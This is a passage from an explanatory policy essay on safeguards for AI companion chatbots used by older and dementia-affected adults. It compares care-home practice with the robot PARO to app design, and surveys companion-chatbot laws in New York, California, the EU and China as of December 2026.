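A carer asks for assent every time she offers PARO. Similarly, a companion app could ask every month whether the user wants to continue, and pause if the user doesn't answer. The question should come in plain words from the company rather than the companion, because people may find it awkward to reject something that talks like a friend. People said goodbye to even the coldest chatbot in Kirk's study, which suggests this awkwardness.

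A chatbot is in one way easier to refuse than a robot, because the user can put the phone down. Some of that advantage is lost when an app sends notifications or a device speaks first, much as the robot Lovot rolls up to someone in a wheelchair. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), China's Interim Measures for human-like AI services require providers to offer a convenient way to exit, such as a button or a voice command, and forbid them to keep the conversation going after the user asks to leave. A user who has lost her speech still needs another person to notice that she has turned away.

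Time limits are easy to program, but lawmakers have set them too high to affect most users. California's new law for children (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) will set default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day. The heaviest user in Fang's trial averaged less than half an hour a day, so these limits would rarely have affected any of its adult participants, including those who scored highest on dependence. A child who used the full two hours a day would spend more time with a companion in four days than Moyle's residents spent with PARO, on average, in ten weeks.

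A shorter time limit would not necessarily be safer, because a fixed cut-off could end a conversation just when someone is upset. An app could soften the ending by giving ten minutes' warning and suggesting a call to a friend, much as a carer walks a resident to tea after a robot session.

The human who reviews a resident's notes is harder to replace. Nguyen and colleagues found that openly available language models could satisfactorily detect 12 of 14 behaviours linked to overreliance in at least one set-up, though some of the behaviours came from so few users that the result may not hold elsewhere. Software could scan conversations and pass worrying patterns to a trained person, but dependency is probably uncommon, so most alarms would be false. If 2% of 10,000 users were dependent, and the software flagged 80% of them and 10% of everyone else, it would flag 160 dependent users and 980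 others. About one flagged user in seven would be dependent.

Those odds favour the graduated approach that Nguyen and colleagues recommend, in which the response depends on recurring patterns rather than a single message. A reviewer could begin with a friendly question instead of locking the account. The user also has to trust the reviewer, but company staff have an interest in continued use, and a daughter who reads the transcripts may end her mother's only private conversation. A user could instead choose someone in advance to receive a weekly summary of hours and late-night use that leaves out what was said.

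Stopping rules need the most change. A carer takes PARO away when a resident grimaces or shouts, but a chatbot that stopped whenever a user was distressed would cut people off when they most wanted help. It makes more sense to base the rule on the chatbot's behaviour. SB 1119 does this for children by requiring operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from claiming to feel emotion, discouraging breaks, encouraging emotional reliance, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. A company can test for all of these without diagnosing anyone. If a particular user seems to be in trouble, the company could first stop the chatbot's unprompted messages and then offer contact with a person. Suddenly making the companion colder would be risky because the user might feel they had lost it.

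For AI companions, the equivalent of a care home's ending plan is notice before a company retires a model. China requires providers to give advance notice when they close a service, or to publish a notice promptly if they couldn't do so in advance. Users must also be able to copy their chat history. The notice rule covers services that end entirely, so a company that replaces the model behind a familiar name may not have to warn anyone. A good plan would cover that case too, with several weeks' notice and a period in which users can talk to both versions. Kirk's trial suggests that an approaching end can itself make users sadder, so notice may also do some harm. It is also little use to someone who can't remember it. The company would have to tell her carer, and it may not know whether she has one.

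The software counterparts of these safeguards all depend on information that passes through the device. A carer can see that a resident has left dinner untouched or is wearing yesterday's clothes, and knows that the resident's daughter has stopped visiting. The carer can then keep the resident company. Software can detect messages sent at three in the morning, but it can't easily tell grief from ordinary insomnia, and it usually responds with another message.

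### Laws as of December 2026

Lawmakers have acted mainly to protect children and prevent suicide, so most of the rules that resemble care safeguards don't apply to older adults.

| Law | Status | Reminders and limits | Older or impaired adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, S-3008C | In force since 5 November 2025 | AI notice at the start and at least every three hours, at any age | No special rule |
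| California, SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | No special rule |
| California, SB 1119 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July 2027 | Default limits for children | Covered only if the operator treats all users as children |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Ban in force since 2 February 2025 | None | Bans harmful exploitation of vulnerability due to age or disability |
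| China, Interim Measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Reminder every two hours for users who show signs of dependence | Guidance, warnings and prompt help for older users |

The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers AI systems that converse in natural language, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship. It doesn't cover PARO, which doesn't use language. Simple voice assistants are exempt only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses, so the law would probably cover a talking companion such as ElliQ. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots too.

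The law requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if "a reasonable person" would be misled into thinking it human. That standard could fail someone with dementia, who may be misled when a reasonable person would not be. Operators must also have a protocol for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The enacted law requires reminders every three hours for minors only, though a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, apparently of an earlier version of the bill, describes them for every user.

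SB 1119 goes much further for children. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Operators must either determine users' ages or apply the children's protections to everyone. The age signal that apps will receive places users in one of four brackets, the highest of which is 18 and over, so it doesn't distinguish a 19-year-old student from a 90-year-old widow. The widow would benefit from the rules on flattery and emotional reliance only if she used a service that doesn't check ages.

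New York's law, S-3008C, came earlier, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists it among the companion-chatbot laws already enacted. The law requires operators to have a protocol for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to remind users that they are not communicating with a human. Because the reminders don't depend on age or on what a reasonable person would believe, they protect people with dementia slightly more than California's do. But a person who forgets a reminder within minutes may spend most of the three hours until the next one believing that someone is there.

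Article 5 of the EU's AI Act looks like the closest match for users with dementia, but it applies only to serious cases. It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because the effect alone is enough, a company can break the law without intending to. The ban would probably not cover a resident who talks to a chatbot for four hours a day and misses her card game. The case would be stronger if the companion begged a confused user not to leave and she spent her rent money on it.

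China's rules on AI companions come closest to addressing dependency itself. The Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies published them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). Providers must not induce emotional dependency, damage users' real relationships or design services to replace real social interaction. The last prohibition may be hard to apply to a product for people who have little social contact to replace. When providers detect a threat to a user's life, they must intervene and promptly notify the user's guardian or emergency contact.

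Article 15 requires providers to give older users guidance on healthy use, prominent risk warnings, and prompt answers to questions and requests for help. These requirements are weaker than the December 2025 draft, which would have banned services that simulate family relationships for elderly users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. Latham & Watkins list no such ban in the final Article 15, though providers may not offer virtual relatives to children. The ban would have prevented a chatbot from posing as a resident's son, an idea some of the Swiss interviewees disliked. It might also have denied comfort to older people who knowingly wanted such a service.

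Fines under the Chinese rules are small for a large company, at up to 100,000 yuan (about US$15,000) in serious cases and 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. Regulators can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which is a greater threat to the company but would suddenly deprive users of their companions.

In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, the Fudan University researcher 辛 (2026) contrasts China's draft with the laws in New York and California. 辛 writes that the American laws let users decide how close they get to a chatbot and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas China treats users as vulnerable and tries to shape the relationship. The contrast still fits the rules for American adults, but for children, SB 1119 brings California much closer to China's approach. An article in Just Security argues that the risk affects people of all generations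 and that the United States should regulate it federally.

Age is also a crude way to decide who needs protection. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticize the Interim Measures for identifying vulnerable groups by a single criterion and propose adding a person's mental condition. That would suit dementia better, since a healthy 80-year-old may need no help while a 58-year-old with early dementia needs a lot. But the provider would have to learn who has dementia, and analysing conversations to find out would be covert screening. Users or their families could instead declare the condition during setup, but this would protect only those who have a diagnosis and are willing to share it with a company.
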